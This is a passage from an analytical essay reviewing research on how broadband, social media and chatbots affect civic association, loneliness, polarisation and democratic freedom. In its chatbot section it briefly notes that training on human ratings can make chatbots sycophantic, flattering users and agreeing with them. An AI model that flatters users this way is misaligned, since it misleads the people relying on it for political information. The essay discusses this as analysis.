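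Political parties lost most in proportion to their size. Living 1.84 kilometres closer reduced participation in them by 19%, from a base of only about 3% of people. Participation fell by 10% in voluntary service groups and by just under 4% in trade unions, though the union result is only weakly significant. Professional associations, environmental groups and the scouts showed no clear change. Geraci and colleagues suggest that people kept up the memberships that served their own interests. Unions bargain over their members' pay, and professional associations mostly meet as part of working life, while party members give up free evenings and get little in return.

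Friendships do not seem to have suffered. About 46% of people met friends at least once or twice a week, and living nearer the exchange made no measurable difference. The margin of error was about one percentage point, so a large effect is unlikely. People also talked to their neighbours as often as before and trusted strangers as much. But the survey stopped asking these questions after 2008, when few people had smartphones, so the results do not cover the years that worry Haidt.

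The direction of the estimated effect on associations is more credible than its exact size. In the same surveys, each kilometre closer to the exchange raised the share of people with broadband at home by only 0.50 percentage points. If distance affected membership only through having broadband, 100 extra people with broadband would mean 142 fewer people in associations, which is impossible. Some of the effect must therefore come from faster connections among people who would have had broadband anyway, or from some other difference between near and distant streets. The surveys probably understate how much distance mattered, because many people did not know whether their slow connection counted as broadband. People nearer an exchange also played more online games and used social media more, which supports the speed explanation.

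The effect was about as large in 2010–17 as in 2005–08, although social media spread widely in between. Either social media made little difference to associations, or it helped some recruit members and drew members away from others. For voluntary service groups, the 2010–17 estimate was smaller and no longer clearly different from zero.

### The fibre mistake in East Germany

In *Surfing Alone*, Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann found that broadband, if anything, made Germans more sociable and more active in public life. Their index of social capital combined questions about going to the theatre, concerts and cinemas, seeing friends and relatives, volunteering, taking part in local politics, and interest in politics.

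The first comparison followed the same people from 2001, when hardly anyone had broadband, to 2008. Those who got broadband at home became slightly more active than those who did not, by about 0.05 standard deviations, volunteering more and going out to more events. The only negative estimate was for time with friends and relatives, and it was too small to distinguish from chance. However, people whose lives were becoming busier anyway may have been more likely to get broadband.

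For a better test, they used the East German fibre that could not carry broadband, as Falck and colleagues did for turnout. It served 213 telephone areas with about 11% of East German households. In 2008, people who had been living in these areas were 8 percentage points less likely to have broadband, and their social capital index was 0.113 standard deviations lower than it would otherwise have been. Dividing one by the other gives the effect of having broadband:

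0.113 ÷ 0.08 ≈ 1.4 standard deviations

The published estimate, calculated from unrounded figures, is a gain of 1.3 standard deviations. That would move a person in the middle of the range past about 40 in every 100 people, which is hard to believe of a home internet connection. The instrument is also weak, with an F-statistic of about 6 when it should exceed 10. The margin of error runs from a small loss of 0.16 standard deviations to a very large gain. The study is therefore good evidence against a large loss of social capital in East Germany but poor evidence for a large gain. Deutsche Telekom, which sold most of the broadband, supplied the network data and part of the research funding.

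Geraci and colleagues describe the German result as no effect and suggest two reasons why Britain was different. Germans were already more active in associations and more likely to think that a good citizen should be. In 2005 Germans also used the internet more for following public affairs, learning and keeping in touch, while Britons used it more for shopping, games and other entertainment. On this account, broadband let people in each country do more of what they already preferred.

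This explanation is plausible, and it resembles the one for why broadband raised turnout in Norway and lowered it in England. But it rests on a comparison of only two countries, and the survey figures cover all of Germany, while the fibre mistake happened only in the East. It also doesn't fit well with the fall in turnout in West Germany. The two studies may also be consistent with each other. Living closer to a British exchange changed participation by only about 0.03 standard deviations, a loss small enough that the East German study could easily have missed it.

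### How many people Americans confide in

The best-known evidence that personal ties have weakened comes from a question in the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. In 1985 and 2004, interviewers asked respondents to name the people they had discussed important matters with in the past six months. *Social Isolation in America* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears, 2006) reported that the average number of names had fallen from about three to about two, and that the share of respondents who named nobody had risen from 10% to nearly 25%. Newspapers took this to mean that a quarter of Americans had no one to confide in.

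The sociologist Claude Fischer argued in 2009 that the change was probably an artefact of the survey. Isolation seemed to have risen sharply even among people likely to have someone to talk to, such as those who were married or belonged to several organisations. Answers to other questions about how often Americans saw and spoke to friends showed no comparable drop. Fischer suspected that people had grown tired or impatient by the time they were asked about confidants, because in 2004 that question came late in a long interview, after a series of questions about associations. Anyone who named a confidant then had to answer further questions about that person, so naming nobody was the quickest way to finish.

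McPherson and colleagues defended their result, but later work supported Fischer. Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin (2013) found that the number of people counted as isolated depended heavily on who interviewed them. A few interviewers had recorded an improbable number of people without confidants, possibly to skip the follow-up questions.

Keith Hampton and colleagues repeated the question in a 2008 survey for the Pew Research Center, and also asked who was especially important in people's lives. Only 6% of adults named nobody in answer to either question, and they concluded that severe isolation had hardly changed since 1985. But they also found that people discussed important matters with about a third fewer others than in 1985, and that more of these were relatives, so this part of the original finding may be real.

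In the same survey, people who owned mobile phones and used the internet in various ways tended to have larger and more varied circles of confidants, the opposite of what displacement theory predicts. This is only a correlation, and sociable people have more reason to own a phone. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the internet caused confidants to disappear.

More recent surveys measure support rather than conversation. Across 22 European countries, 8% of people say they have no close friends and 3% say they have no close relatives, according to an OECD report covered by Euronews (2025). The OECD's *Trends in social connections* reports that across all 38 OECD countries, the share of people with no friends or relatives to count on in trouble rose by less than one percentage point, from 8.9% in 2017–19 to 9.6% in 2022–23.

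### Kraut's internet paradox

In the mid-1990s, Robert Kraut and colleagues gave computers and internet connections to families in Pittsburgh and followed them for a year or two. *Internet Paradox* (1998) covers 169 people in 73 households. Those who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families, have slightly smaller social circles, and report more loneliness and more symptoms of depression. The researchers called this a paradox because people had used the internet mainly to communicate, and communication usually does people good.

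The study had no comparison group of families without the internet, so it could only compare heavy users with light ones. The effects were also small. Kraut and colleagues followed up with the participants about three years after the study began and reported in *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) that most of the harm had faded. In a new sample of people who had recently bought a computer or a television, heavier internet users generally became more involved with others.

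In 1995 most people's friends and relatives were not online, so a new user who wanted company there had to find it among strangers. A few years later, new users could write to people they already knew. If this explains the reversal, the same technology can displace social ties when few people have it and support them once many do.

However, outgoing people and those with plenty of support benefited most, while people with little support did worse the more they used the internet. An average effect near zero can therefore hide a widening gap between people with many friends and people with few. Lonely people also tend to prefer talking online, where they feel more in control, so a survey showing that heavy users are lonelier doesn't establish whether the loneliness or the heavy use came first.

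### Less time together

People spend less time together than they used to. The OECD combined surveys from 21 European countries that asked how often people met friends and family they did not live with, and how often they contacted them by phone, message or social media. "Liking" a post did not count as contact.

| Share of people who, every day | 2006 | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met family | 17% | 15% | 11% |
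| Met friends | 21% | 16% | 12% |
| Contacted family remotely | 23% | 26% | 29% |
| Contacted friends remotely | 24% | 26% | 28% |
| Met friends (ages 16–24) | 53% | 44% | 36% |

Daily meetings with friends became rarer well before the pandemic. The OECD found the same decline in weekly meetings, so people were not just switching from daily to weekly contact, which would hardly be isolation. The pandemic probably caused some of the fall between 2015 and 2022, especially among people over 65. The share of that age group who never met friends rose from 5.9% to 11.4%, perhaps because many still feared infection.

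The table shows that people met less and messaged more. Displacement could explain both changes, but so could long working hours or high rents, if these kept friends apart and they turned to their phones to make up for it. Messages also can't have replaced all the meetings, because daily meetings with friends fell by 9 percentage points while daily remote contact rose by only 4.

Between 2015 and 2022, the share of young people who met friends daily fell by 8 percentage points, the largest drop of any age group. They were also the only age group whose remote contact with friends did not increase. If phones had simply moved their friendships online, that contact should have risen. One possible reason it didn't is that young people now use their phones largely to watch videos by strangers. The writer Matthew Yglesias, quoted in deBoer's *Sometimes Things Get Worse* (2025), argues that most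 of what people watch on TikTok, YouTube and Meta's platforms is "not social at all". If he is right, these platforms are now more like the television Putnam wrote about than the email Kraut wrote about.

The American figures are similar. In *The Anti-Social Century*, a 2025 essay in *The Atlantic*, the journalist Derek Thompson reports that Americans spent over 20% less time socialising in person in 2023 than in 2003. Among unmarried men and people under 25, the fall was more than 35%. Time spent helping people outside the immediate family has fallen by more than a third since the early 2000s. *America is becoming a nation of homebodies*, an article by researchers in *The Conversation*, reports that Americans have been spending more time at home since at least 2003, and that the end of the pandemic did not reverse this.

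Time at home is not always time alone, since many people live with a partner or children. Smartphones may have sped up the decline in socialising, but they did not begin it. The detailed American survey began in 2003, four years before the iPhone, and Thompson traces a slower decline back to 1965.

### Are people lonelier?

Loneliness is the feeling of having less company than one wants, and it has changed much less than the time people spend together. In 22 European countries, 5.7% of people said in 2018 that they had felt lonely most or all of the time in the past four weeks, compared with 5.8% in 2022, a difference that could be due to chance. People who live alone are far more likely to feel lonely than others (14% against 3.6% in 2022), but their loneliness fell slightly over those years. The OECD suggests that lockdowns may have strained relations in households where several people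 had to work in the same space.

More people did feel lonely a little or some of the time, and the share who never felt lonely fell from 59% to 51%. Occasional loneliness is normal, so this is not an epidemic, though it may be an early sign of something worse.

Young people's answers changed most. The share of 16- to 24-year-olds who never felt lonely fell by 14 percentage points, compared with 5 points among people over 65. The share who felt lonely most or all of the time rose by about one point among the young and fell by half a point among the old, though the old remained the loneliest group. An average for all ages therefore understates how much loneliness increased among the young.

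Two surveys four years apart, with a pandemic between them, cannot establish a long-term trend. Later figures differ by country. In Norway, young people's loneliness fell more than that of any other age group between 2021 and 2025. In England and Canada, loneliness has stayed at pandemic levels or risen. In Ireland, 5.6% of young people felt lonely most or all of the time in 2022, and The Irish Times' *Young people report higher levels of loneliness than their elders do* (2025) reports the same figure for 2024. The improvement among young Norwegians would not be expected if phones were the main cause, but if lockdowns were, most countries should eventually see a similar fall.

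The timing also suggests that less time together does not necessarily mean more loneliness. Daily meetings with friends had been falling in Europe since 2006, but the few available measures of how people felt about their relationships were mostly stable or slightly better until the pandemic. The writer Kenan Malik notes in *loneliness is not inside your head* (2024) that researchers still dispute whether loneliness has increased from one generation to the next.

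Thompson accepts much of this, and it makes him more worried. He thinks commentators have reduced the change to a problem of loneliness, when the more important change is that people are choosing to be alone. Lonely people have a reason to call a friend, but people who are content with a screen can drop out of a bowling league without feeling lonely. If he is right, surveys of loneliness will miss most of the damage to public life.

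### An old fear with some new evidence

Thompson blames the long decline on a series of technologies. Michigan Public (2025) summarises his account: cars let Americans move from dense cities to suburbs, television kept them indoors, and smartphones then let them withdraw even from people in the same room. This fits the decline better than an explanation that begins with Facebook. But it rests on the order of events, and many other things changed over those decades, including women's work, the age of marriage and the strength of unions.

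Hampton and Wellman, in *Lost and Saved . . . Again*, reply that people have been mourning the loss of community for centuries. The North African scholar Ibn Khaldun wrote in 1377 that solidarity weakened as societies moved from tribal to urban life. Thomas Jefferson compared the mobs of great cities to sores on a body. By the 1960s, the Canadian sociologist S. D. Clark had noticed that scholars who once condemned the city now praised it and condemned the suburbs.

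Hampton and Wellman also argue that the old communities deserve less regret than they get. In a village where everyone knew everyone, neighbours helped in an emergency, but they also enforced conformity and punished heretics. Church, family and tradition kept out unfamiliar ideas more thoroughly than algorithms do. Most people now have a personal set of contacts from work, family, old schools and hobbies who may never meet one another, an arrangement Hampton and Wellman call *networked individualism*. Until recently, people lost many of these contacts when they moved or changed jobs. Social media help preserve them, so someone can learn that an old colleague is ill without having phoned them in ten years.

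This is a good answer to nostalgia, but it answers only part of the claim. Hampton and Wellman concede that people have become less involved in groups, which is the change that mattered most to Putnam. Keeping in touch with old colleagues on Facebook may help someone find a job, but it does not replace the groups that run food banks or choose council candidates. Hampton and Wellman also admit that their research has paid less attention to people who struggle with disconnection, and they wrote in 2018, before the latest falls in the time people spend together.

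The essayist David Sessions objects on more political grounds. According to deBoer, who disagrees with him, Sessions calls current worries about loneliness, smartphones and social media "neo-atomization discourses". Sessions considers them a moral panic that helps social conservatives, because it blames technology alone for social breakdown and expresses moral disapproval in the language of epidemics and addiction. He points to a similar panic about alienation in the 1950s and to the disputed research on phones and mental health.

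DeBoer replies that earlier fears prove nothing about present ones, since people in the past may have been right to worry, as he thinks they were about television. He also complains that defenders of technology demand stronger evidence for its harms than for most other claims about society. He is right about the history, since a long record of similar complaints is a reason to check whether each new one is true. The results differ by type of social tie. The evidence that close friendships have collapsed is weak, but the British evidence that broadband drew people away from political parties and voluntary groups is fairly good.

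In *Voluntary Twitter Extinction Society*, Damage argues that economic change and the decline of parties and unions had already isolated people, and that the internet flourished as a substitute for the associations they had lost. Putnam's dates for the decline of associations are consistent with this. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because British people living near a telephone exchange began leaving associations faster than others only after broadband arrived.

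The studies of Africa and Russia found that protest became more common as phones and social networks spread, which counts against the view that smartphones leave people powerless. The Nepalis who brought down their government belonged to the generation that Haidt considers most damaged by phones. Arendt's account of isolated individuals does not fit them well, but Putnam's worry about associations still applies, because they lacked an organisation and people have usually learned to run one in parties and voluntary groups.

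## From effects on individuals to effects on whole countries

A trial can measure what happens when one person quits Facebook and everyone else stays. But mass adoption may also have changed the newspapers that person reads, the politicians on the ballot and the habits of friends, and the trial cannot measure those changes. Facebook's effect on a whole country could therefore be much larger or much smaller than the effect found in a trial.

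### A model with two terms

A simple formula separates the two kinds of effect:

outcome = a × own use + b × everyone's use

Own use is 1 for someone on the platform and 0 for someone who isn't, and everyone's use is the share of the population on it. The effect of a person's own use is a, and b is the spillover from everyone's use, which reaches users and non-users alike. Both groups in a trial live in the same society, so the b term is the same for each. It cancels out when researchers subtract one group's average from the other's, so the trial estimates only a.

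Suppose 80% of a country joins a new network. Using it adds half a point to a person's thermometer gap between the parties, so a is 0.5. But b is much larger, at 10, because newspapers and politicians compete for attention on the network by attacking opponents, and everyone hears the attacks.

effect found in a trial = 0.5 points

effect on the country = 0.5 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.8 = 8.4 points

The opposite can also happen. Suppose the network's reminders make a user 5 percentage points more likely to vote, and the parties respond by closing the local offices whose volunteers used to knock on doors. Everyone loses those visits, so b is −4.5.

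effect found in a trial = 5 points

effect on the country = 5 × 0.8 − 4.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 points

These numbers are invented, but they show that a precise estimate of a puts no limit on b.

Rollout studies do better because they include spillovers within each town. They still miss anything that changes nationally, because towns with and without early broadband have the same prime minister and television news.

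### How one person's use affects others

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, calls it a local intervention when one person quits and a global one when everybody does. He compares social media to smoking in a cramped, badly ventilated block of flats. One tenant who gives up still breathes the neighbours' smoke, so the benefit to that tenant understates what would happen if the whole building stopped. (He adds that he is not claiming social media are as harmful as cigarettes.)

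Felton, writing about teenagers' mental health, describes four ways other people's use of social media could affect a girl who has quit. Her friends may show her posts on their phones. Their anxiety may spread to her. They may meet less in person, or arrange things online without her. And institutions may adapt; news outlets, for example, may publish more negative stories because those get shared more.

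All four have plausible political equivalents. For example, a politician who writes a speech so that supporters will share a clip of it gives the same speech to people without a social media account. Some of the rollout evidence suggests that such spillovers happen. Russians who had never been online heard about Navalny's film, and English councils seem to have cut spending after broadband reduced turnout.

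The best measurement of a political spillover comes from Facebook's 2010 voting message. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends. The total was more than five times the direct effect, and it still leaves out any response by parties or the press.

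Trials of quitting also differ from mass adoption because leaving may not undo the effects of joining. Bak-Coleman and colleagues imagine testing a language app by asking people who have used it for years to stop for a week. They would still speak the language, but it would be wrong to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. X's ranked feed may be a real example, since turning it on shifted opinions and turning it off did not shift them back. Results from short trials can even point in the wrong direction. Smokers who stop for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, while the health benefits take much longer to appear.

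Bak-Coleman and colleagues conclude that trials of social media will usually underestimate its effect on society. This is likely when friends keep passing on posts, or when there is hysteresis, their term for effects that don't reverse when the cause is removed. It is less certain when institutions respond, because their response could offset an effect as easily as enlarge it, as with the parties that stopped knocking on doors. The argument explains why a small effect in a trial doesn't show that social media is harmless, but the same reasoning could be used to defend any accusation against any technology, so anyone who thinks that b is large still needs evidence of it.

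Researchers could get some of that evidence by randomly assigning whole groups, such as schools or towns, instead of individuals. Platforms have long tested their own products this way, but the academics who worked with Meta in 2020 assigned individuals. Felton cites one recent trial, by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani, which suggests that leaving social media has a larger effect per person when the people around the participant are also asked to leave. Only about a third of those other people left, which makes the result hard to interpret. Even a perfect trial of this kind would not measure any effects that social media has by changing national newspapers and parties.

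### Users who would rather nobody used the platform

Spillovers can make people use a platform that they wish did not exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They first measured how much each student would need to be paid to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much each would need to be paid, or would pay, to have all participating students at the university leave together. They promised to carry out the group departure if they recruited two-thirds of the university's students.

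| Average value to students | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment users needed to leave if the other participants were also leaving | $40 | $36 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone, including themselves, to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Amount non-users would pay for the others to leave | $67 | $39 |

In the two-term model, a is the value of using TikTok when others use it, or $59. If everyone's use leaves the average user $28 worse off, then a + b is −$28, and b must be −$87. Students without an account provide a more direct estimate of b, because only b affects them. They would pay $67, which is reasonably close to $87. The model is too simple, though, because a depends on everyone's use. The second row of the table shows that TikTok is worth less to a user when fewer others are on it.

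Among active users, 64% of those on TikTok and 48% of those on Instagram were worse off because the platform existed. The most common reason they gave for staying was fear of missing out. A similar experiment with map apps found that students wanted those to exist, so the users were not just expressing a dislike of technology companies or phones.

Students may have answered the question about the larger plan less carefully if they thought it would never happen. But on average they put its chances at about 45% for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely were even keener for everyone to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues measured what students want and did not directly measure polarisation or turnout. Still, their experiment shows that a and b can have opposite signs, with b the larger of the two.

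### Polarisation among the young and the old

If using the internet makes people more polarised, the groups that use it most should have polarised most. *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2017) tested this with face-to-face surveys of Americans from 1996 to 2012. Its index of polarisation combined nine measures, including the thermometer gap, how consistently people took liberal or conservative positions, and how often they voted for the same party for president and Congress.

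The index rose by 0.38 points among people aged 75 and over but by only 0.05 among those under 40, and eight of the nine measures rose more in the older group. Yet in 2012 fewer than 20% of the older group used social media, compared with 80% of the younger one. The three economists later added data from the 2016 election, and reported in a brief for the Cato Institute that polarisation had risen twice as much among people over 65 as among those under 40. They also found that Donald Trump did at least as well as earlier Republican candidates among people unlikely to be online, and no better among those likely to be online. That fits the later finding that Twitter reduced his vote.

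This is good evidence against the idea that social media polarise mainly the people who use them. It is much weaker evidence about the country as a whole, because comparing two groups of Americans removes b just as a trial does:

change among the young − change among the old = a × (rise in young people's use − rise in old people's use)

If social media made politicians and television more hostile, people of all ages would have noticed, and pensioners who watch a lot of television news might have noticed most. Boxell and colleagues accept that the young could have influenced the old in this way, but argue in the brief that such spillovers would have to be "quite large, relative to the direct effect" for the internet to be the main cause. They are right, but if the direct effect is close to zero, spillovers many times larger could still be modest.

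The comparison is also weaker for the internet than for social media, because it depends on how much each group's use grew. Until 2008, internet access grew about as much among the over-75s as among the young, who started from a higher level. After that, it grew faster among the over-75s. Only social media use, which was rare at any age in 1996, clearly grew more among the young.

In *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization*, academics at the Polarization Research Lab object instead to averaging such different measures. In the version with data to 2016, voting for a single party and holding consistent positions increased more among people likely to use the internet, and the average hides this. They also criticise the economists for mostly predicting internet use from traits such as age, race and education, although the survey had asked people about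 it.

The same version estimates that rising internet use accounts for at most 17% of the growth in polarisation. That figure covers only the effect of each group's own use. Any effect of everyone's use would be counted in the general trend over time, so the internet's total effect could be larger.

### Twelve countries over four decades

A comparison of countries can include b, because each country has its own parties and newspapers. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, combines 149 surveys from 12 rich democracies. Meta cited this study in its reply to Haidt. In the United States, the thermometer gap rose from 27.4 points in 1978 to 56.3 in 2020. The table gives each country's average change per decade and its separate trends before and after 2000.

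| Country | Whole period (points per decade) | Before 2000 | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +5.6 | +2.8 | +9.3 |
| Switzerland | +5.1 | +6.8 | +0.4 |
| France | +2.6 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
| Denmark | +2.1 | +1.7 | +3.4 |
| Canada | +1.5 | −0.1 | +4.7 |
| New Zealand | +1.4 | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Japan | −0.3 | −2.3 | +6.6 |
| Australia | −0.5 | −4.7 | +0.5 |
| Britain | −1.1 | −2.0 | −0.1 |
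| Norway | −1.5 | −3.0 | +0.4 |
| Sweden | −3.0 | −5.3 | +3.4 |
| Germany | −3.7 | −4.6 | −2.4 |

Over the whole period, affective polarisation rose in six countries and fell in six, although the internet spread in all of them. Countries where people adopted the internet or online news faster did not polarise faster. In an earlier version covering nine countries, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2020) concluded that factors more particular to the United States, such as partisan cable news and growing racial divisions, explained the pattern better than the internet did. The summary of the final article, published in 2024, no longer includes this claim.

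The last two columns suggest why caution was sensible. Most of the surveys before 2000 come from years when few people were online, so the trend for the whole period is a poor test of the internet's effect. In 11 of the 12 countries, polarisation rose faster or fell more slowly after 2000 than before, which fits the view that the internet is to blame. But many countries had only three to six surveys after 2000, and the change in trend is statistically significant only in the United States and Sweden. The same countries also went through a financial crisis and arguments over immigration in those years, which could also explain the change. And Germans came to dislike other parties less as they moved online, so either the internet does not increase affective polarisation everywhere or something else in Germany outweighed its effect.

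Boxell and colleagues found that polarisation among voters was more closely associated with polarisation among politicians than with any other factor they examined. Politicians may have polarised voters independently of the internet, or the internet may have polarised voters by leading politicians to take harder positions to win attention online. Twelve countries are too few to separate these explanations statistically. However, American politicians began to move apart well before the internet, so it cannot have started that process in the United States.

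### What 496 articles found

The systematic review by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues is the widest survey of the evidence. They searched two academic databases for work published before 15 September 2021 and found 3,509 articles. Two people screened the titles and abstracts, which left 474 articles, and the team added 22 from earlier reviews. The articles reported 354 associations between digital media and the ten most studied political outcomes. The team classed each association as good for democracy, bad for democracy or having no clear direction.

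| Outcome | Direction of most associations | Studies able to identify causes |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Good | Mostly good |
| Political knowledge | Good, less consistently | Mostly good |
| Variety of news people see | Good, less consistently | Few |
| Willingness to express opinions | Divided | Few |
| Trust in institutions | Bad, very consistently | Mostly bad |
| Polarisation | Bad | Mostly bad, with exceptions |
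| Support for populists | Bad | Mostly bad |
| Online hate and hate crime | Bad | Bad in the few that exist |
| Exposure to misinformation | Bad | Few |
| Like-minded social networks | Bad, less consistently | Few |

The 24 causal studies, about 5% of the total, mostly agreed with the correlations, which is reassuring. But the studies measured things too differently to combine, so the review counted the direction of each effect and ignored its size. An effect of 0.01 standard deviations therefore counted as much as one of 0.5. The search also ended before the results of Meta's 2020 election experiments appeared, so a count made today would include more null results.

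The implications of some findings depend on what people would have seen without social media. In Levy's experiment, news from the other side slightly reduced dislike of the opposing party. This implies that social media reduce polarisation if they show people more of such news than they would otherwise see, and increase it if they show them less. According to the review, researchers seldom know what people would otherwise have seen.

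The published results may also overstate the benefits. Among the favourable and unfavourable results for outcomes such as participation and knowledge, 76% were favourable when the researchers had not made their data public, compared with 58% when they had. The 58% is based on 33 results, so chance may explain part of the difference. Researchers had registered their plans in advance for only 13 of the 354 associations.

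In the review, most of the benefits appeared in emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, while most of the harm appeared in Europe and the United States, and partly in Russia. This makes sense if digital media help most where people had little independent news before. Reading right-wing websites increased votes for the far right in southern Europe, but strong public broadcasters seemed to weaken this effect in the north. In Russia, social media increased hate crimes only where nationalist feeling was already common.

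However, causal studies of participation mostly examined voting in established democracies and protest elsewhere, so the contrast between the two groups of countries may partly reflect what researchers chose to measure. The reviewers found no causal studies of participation in the authoritarian states of Africa and the Middle East. The 3G study is a better guide for trust because it used the same survey questions in every country.

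### Twenty years of declining freedom

Freedom House, which publishes *Freedom on the Net*, also publishes *Freedom in the World*, an annual report that scores political rights and civil liberties in nearly every country. In each of the 20 years from 2006 to 2025, scores fell in more countries than they rose. Facebook opened to the general public in September 2006, so the decline began at about the same time as the growth of social media.

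The match in timing is weak evidence that one caused the other. Anything that has grown steadily since 2006 fits the decline equally well, including China's economic power and the average age of the world's population. The internet also spread for a decade before 2006, while freedom was mostly increasing. One could blame social media rather than the earlier web, but that would mean choosing the explanation after seeing the dates.

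Differences between countries also show no simple link between internet use and democracy. Nearly everyone in Finland, Norway and Sweden has been online for years, and all three still score close to 100 out of 100. Soldiers overthrew the governments of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023, when most people there did not use the internet. But strong courts may protect Finland from harm that social media do elsewhere, and coups have many causes.

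Politics can also affect the internet, since rulers who crush the opposition tend to censor the internet too. Or the internet may reduce freedom by making protest easier, if frightened governments respond with arrests and new laws. Studies of individuals would then find more participation, which the review counts as good for democracy, while the country became less free. The review and the scores can both be right, because the review covers what citizens think and do, while the scores mostly reflect how governments treat them.

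A convincing test would need countries that went online at different times for reasons unrelated to politics. Undersea cables might have created such differences in timing, although governments influenced where the cables landed. There are also fewer than 200 countries, and they differ in so many ways that only a large effect would be detectable. Researchers cannot solve this problem by comparing regions, as they did for turnout and trust, because all the regions of a country share the same parliament and supreme court.

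## Chatbots as a source of political information

A chatbot is a program built on a large language model that converses in ordinary language. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public only in November 2022, so nobody can yet compare countries over decades of chatbot use. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) cites company figures of more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and more than a billion monthly users for Google's Gemini. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they had used a chatbot, and a quarter said they used one every day. The most common purpose was searching for information, which 42% of adults said they had done with a chatbot.

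The effect of broadband on turnout seemed to depend on what people gave up to go online, and the effect of chatbots on what people know about politics may likewise depend on what they replace. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a new law may learn less than they would have from a newspaper, but more than they would have from a post on X.

### How chatbots differ from feeds

| | Feed | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
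| Who speaks | Friends, politicians, journalists, activists | One program that draws on what many people have written |
| Who selects | An algorithm picks the posts | The user picks the question, and the program picks the facts |
| Audience | Other users can watch, like and reply | Usually none |
| Goal of training | Predicting clicks, likes and replies | Predicting text, then giving answers that people rate highly |
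| Control | A few companies | A few companies, though anyone can download some models |
| Income | Mostly advertising | Mostly subscriptions and business customers, with some advertising |

On a social media feed, a user can see that a senator wrote one post and an activist wrote another. If she asks a chatbot about a health bill, she gets a single answer based on sources she may never open. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* points out that the chatbot determines what to leave out and what to present as consensus.

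A chatbot mostly answers the questions people ask it, so they learn less about politics by chance than they would from a social media feed. People with no interest in politics may therefore learn little about it from a chatbot.

Conversations with chatbots usually have no audience, so users can't win applause by insulting the other party and needn't fear the crowd of angry strangers that Haidt's professors fear. But people don't learn from a private answer what others think. In the threshold model, a chatbot could tell both Ana and Ben about a minister's corruption, but Ben still could not see whether Ana planned to march. *AI and Democratic Publics* argues more generally that scholars have concentrated too much on deliberation and should study how AI changes the lasting publics through which people act together.

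Companies train chatbots in two main stages, first to predict the next word in a huge collection of text and then to give answers that people rate highly. Making users angry doesn't raise a chatbot's ratings, whereas an angry reply raises a post's score on X. However, people like to hear that they are right, so the second stage can produce *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

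Kotran thinks chatbot companies care most about lawyers, bankers and other business customers, who need accurate answers. The news organisations whose reporting goes into those answers are in a weaker position. Columbia Journalism Review describes their choice as losing advertising revenue or licensing their archives to OpenAI for relatively modest fees. If chatbots put a newspaper out of business, a trial of individual users would not measure the effect on everyone else.

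### The case that chatbots bring people closer together

In *Pro-social media*, the writer Dylan Matthews calls a medium *converging* if it gives people more similar pictures of the world and *diverging* if it gives them less similar ones. The printing press was diverging, because it let Protestants spread their ideas and let readers compare texts that contradicted each other. American television was converging, because 90% of the sets in use at dinner time in the mid-1960s showed one of three network newscasts, all of which relied heavily on official sources. Matthews thinks social media resemble the printing press, while chatbots resemble network television because the main models are trained on similar text and behave much the same for everyone until a user gives them context.

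Matthews's main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which people on X often use to settle arguments. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, conservatives on X attacked the investor Paul Graham for his comment on the killing. Some users asked Grok whether Good had been trying to run the agent over. Grok answered that she had not, and that the agent was not justified in using lethal force. Matthews reports that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini gave similar answers. He accepts that people may not believe what a chatbot tells them, but expects its answers to influence them on average.

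Dan Williams, who thinks social media helped populists by removing gatekeepers, expects chatbots to give experts back some of their influence. His essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), calls language models "a technocratising force". His main reason is that AI companies hope to make huge profits by selling expert-level intelligence, and partisan or false answers would spoil the product, harm their reputations and expose them to lawsuits. Hvylya's *LLMs as new intelligence bureaus* reports that Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to gather facts and explain them to citizens.

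John Burn-Murdoch tried to measure this effect for the *Financial Times* in March 2026, with data from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey, as Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes. A critical article by James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026) describes the method. Burn-Murdoch used language models to simulate users, gave half of them opinions based on survey data, and had them discuss politics with the main chatbots. He then calculated where each user would end up:

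new opinion = 0.8 × user's first opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

He concluded that chatbots nudge people away from extremes and towards the views of experts. Suppose opinions run from 0 to 100. One user starts at 10, another starts at 90, and the chatbot gives both an answer of 50:

first user = 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18

second user = 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82

The gap between them falls from 80 points to 64, but the formula would give this result even if no real person changed their mind. If the chatbot gave the users flattering answers of 20 and 80, the gap would still fall to 76. The analysis can therefore test whether chatbots give moderate answers to people with extreme views, but not whether those people would believe them. Rosen-Birch also objects that the study Burn-Murdoch cited to justify the 20% tested chatbots with instructions to persuade, which ordinary chatbots don't have.

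### Flattery, owners and biased experts

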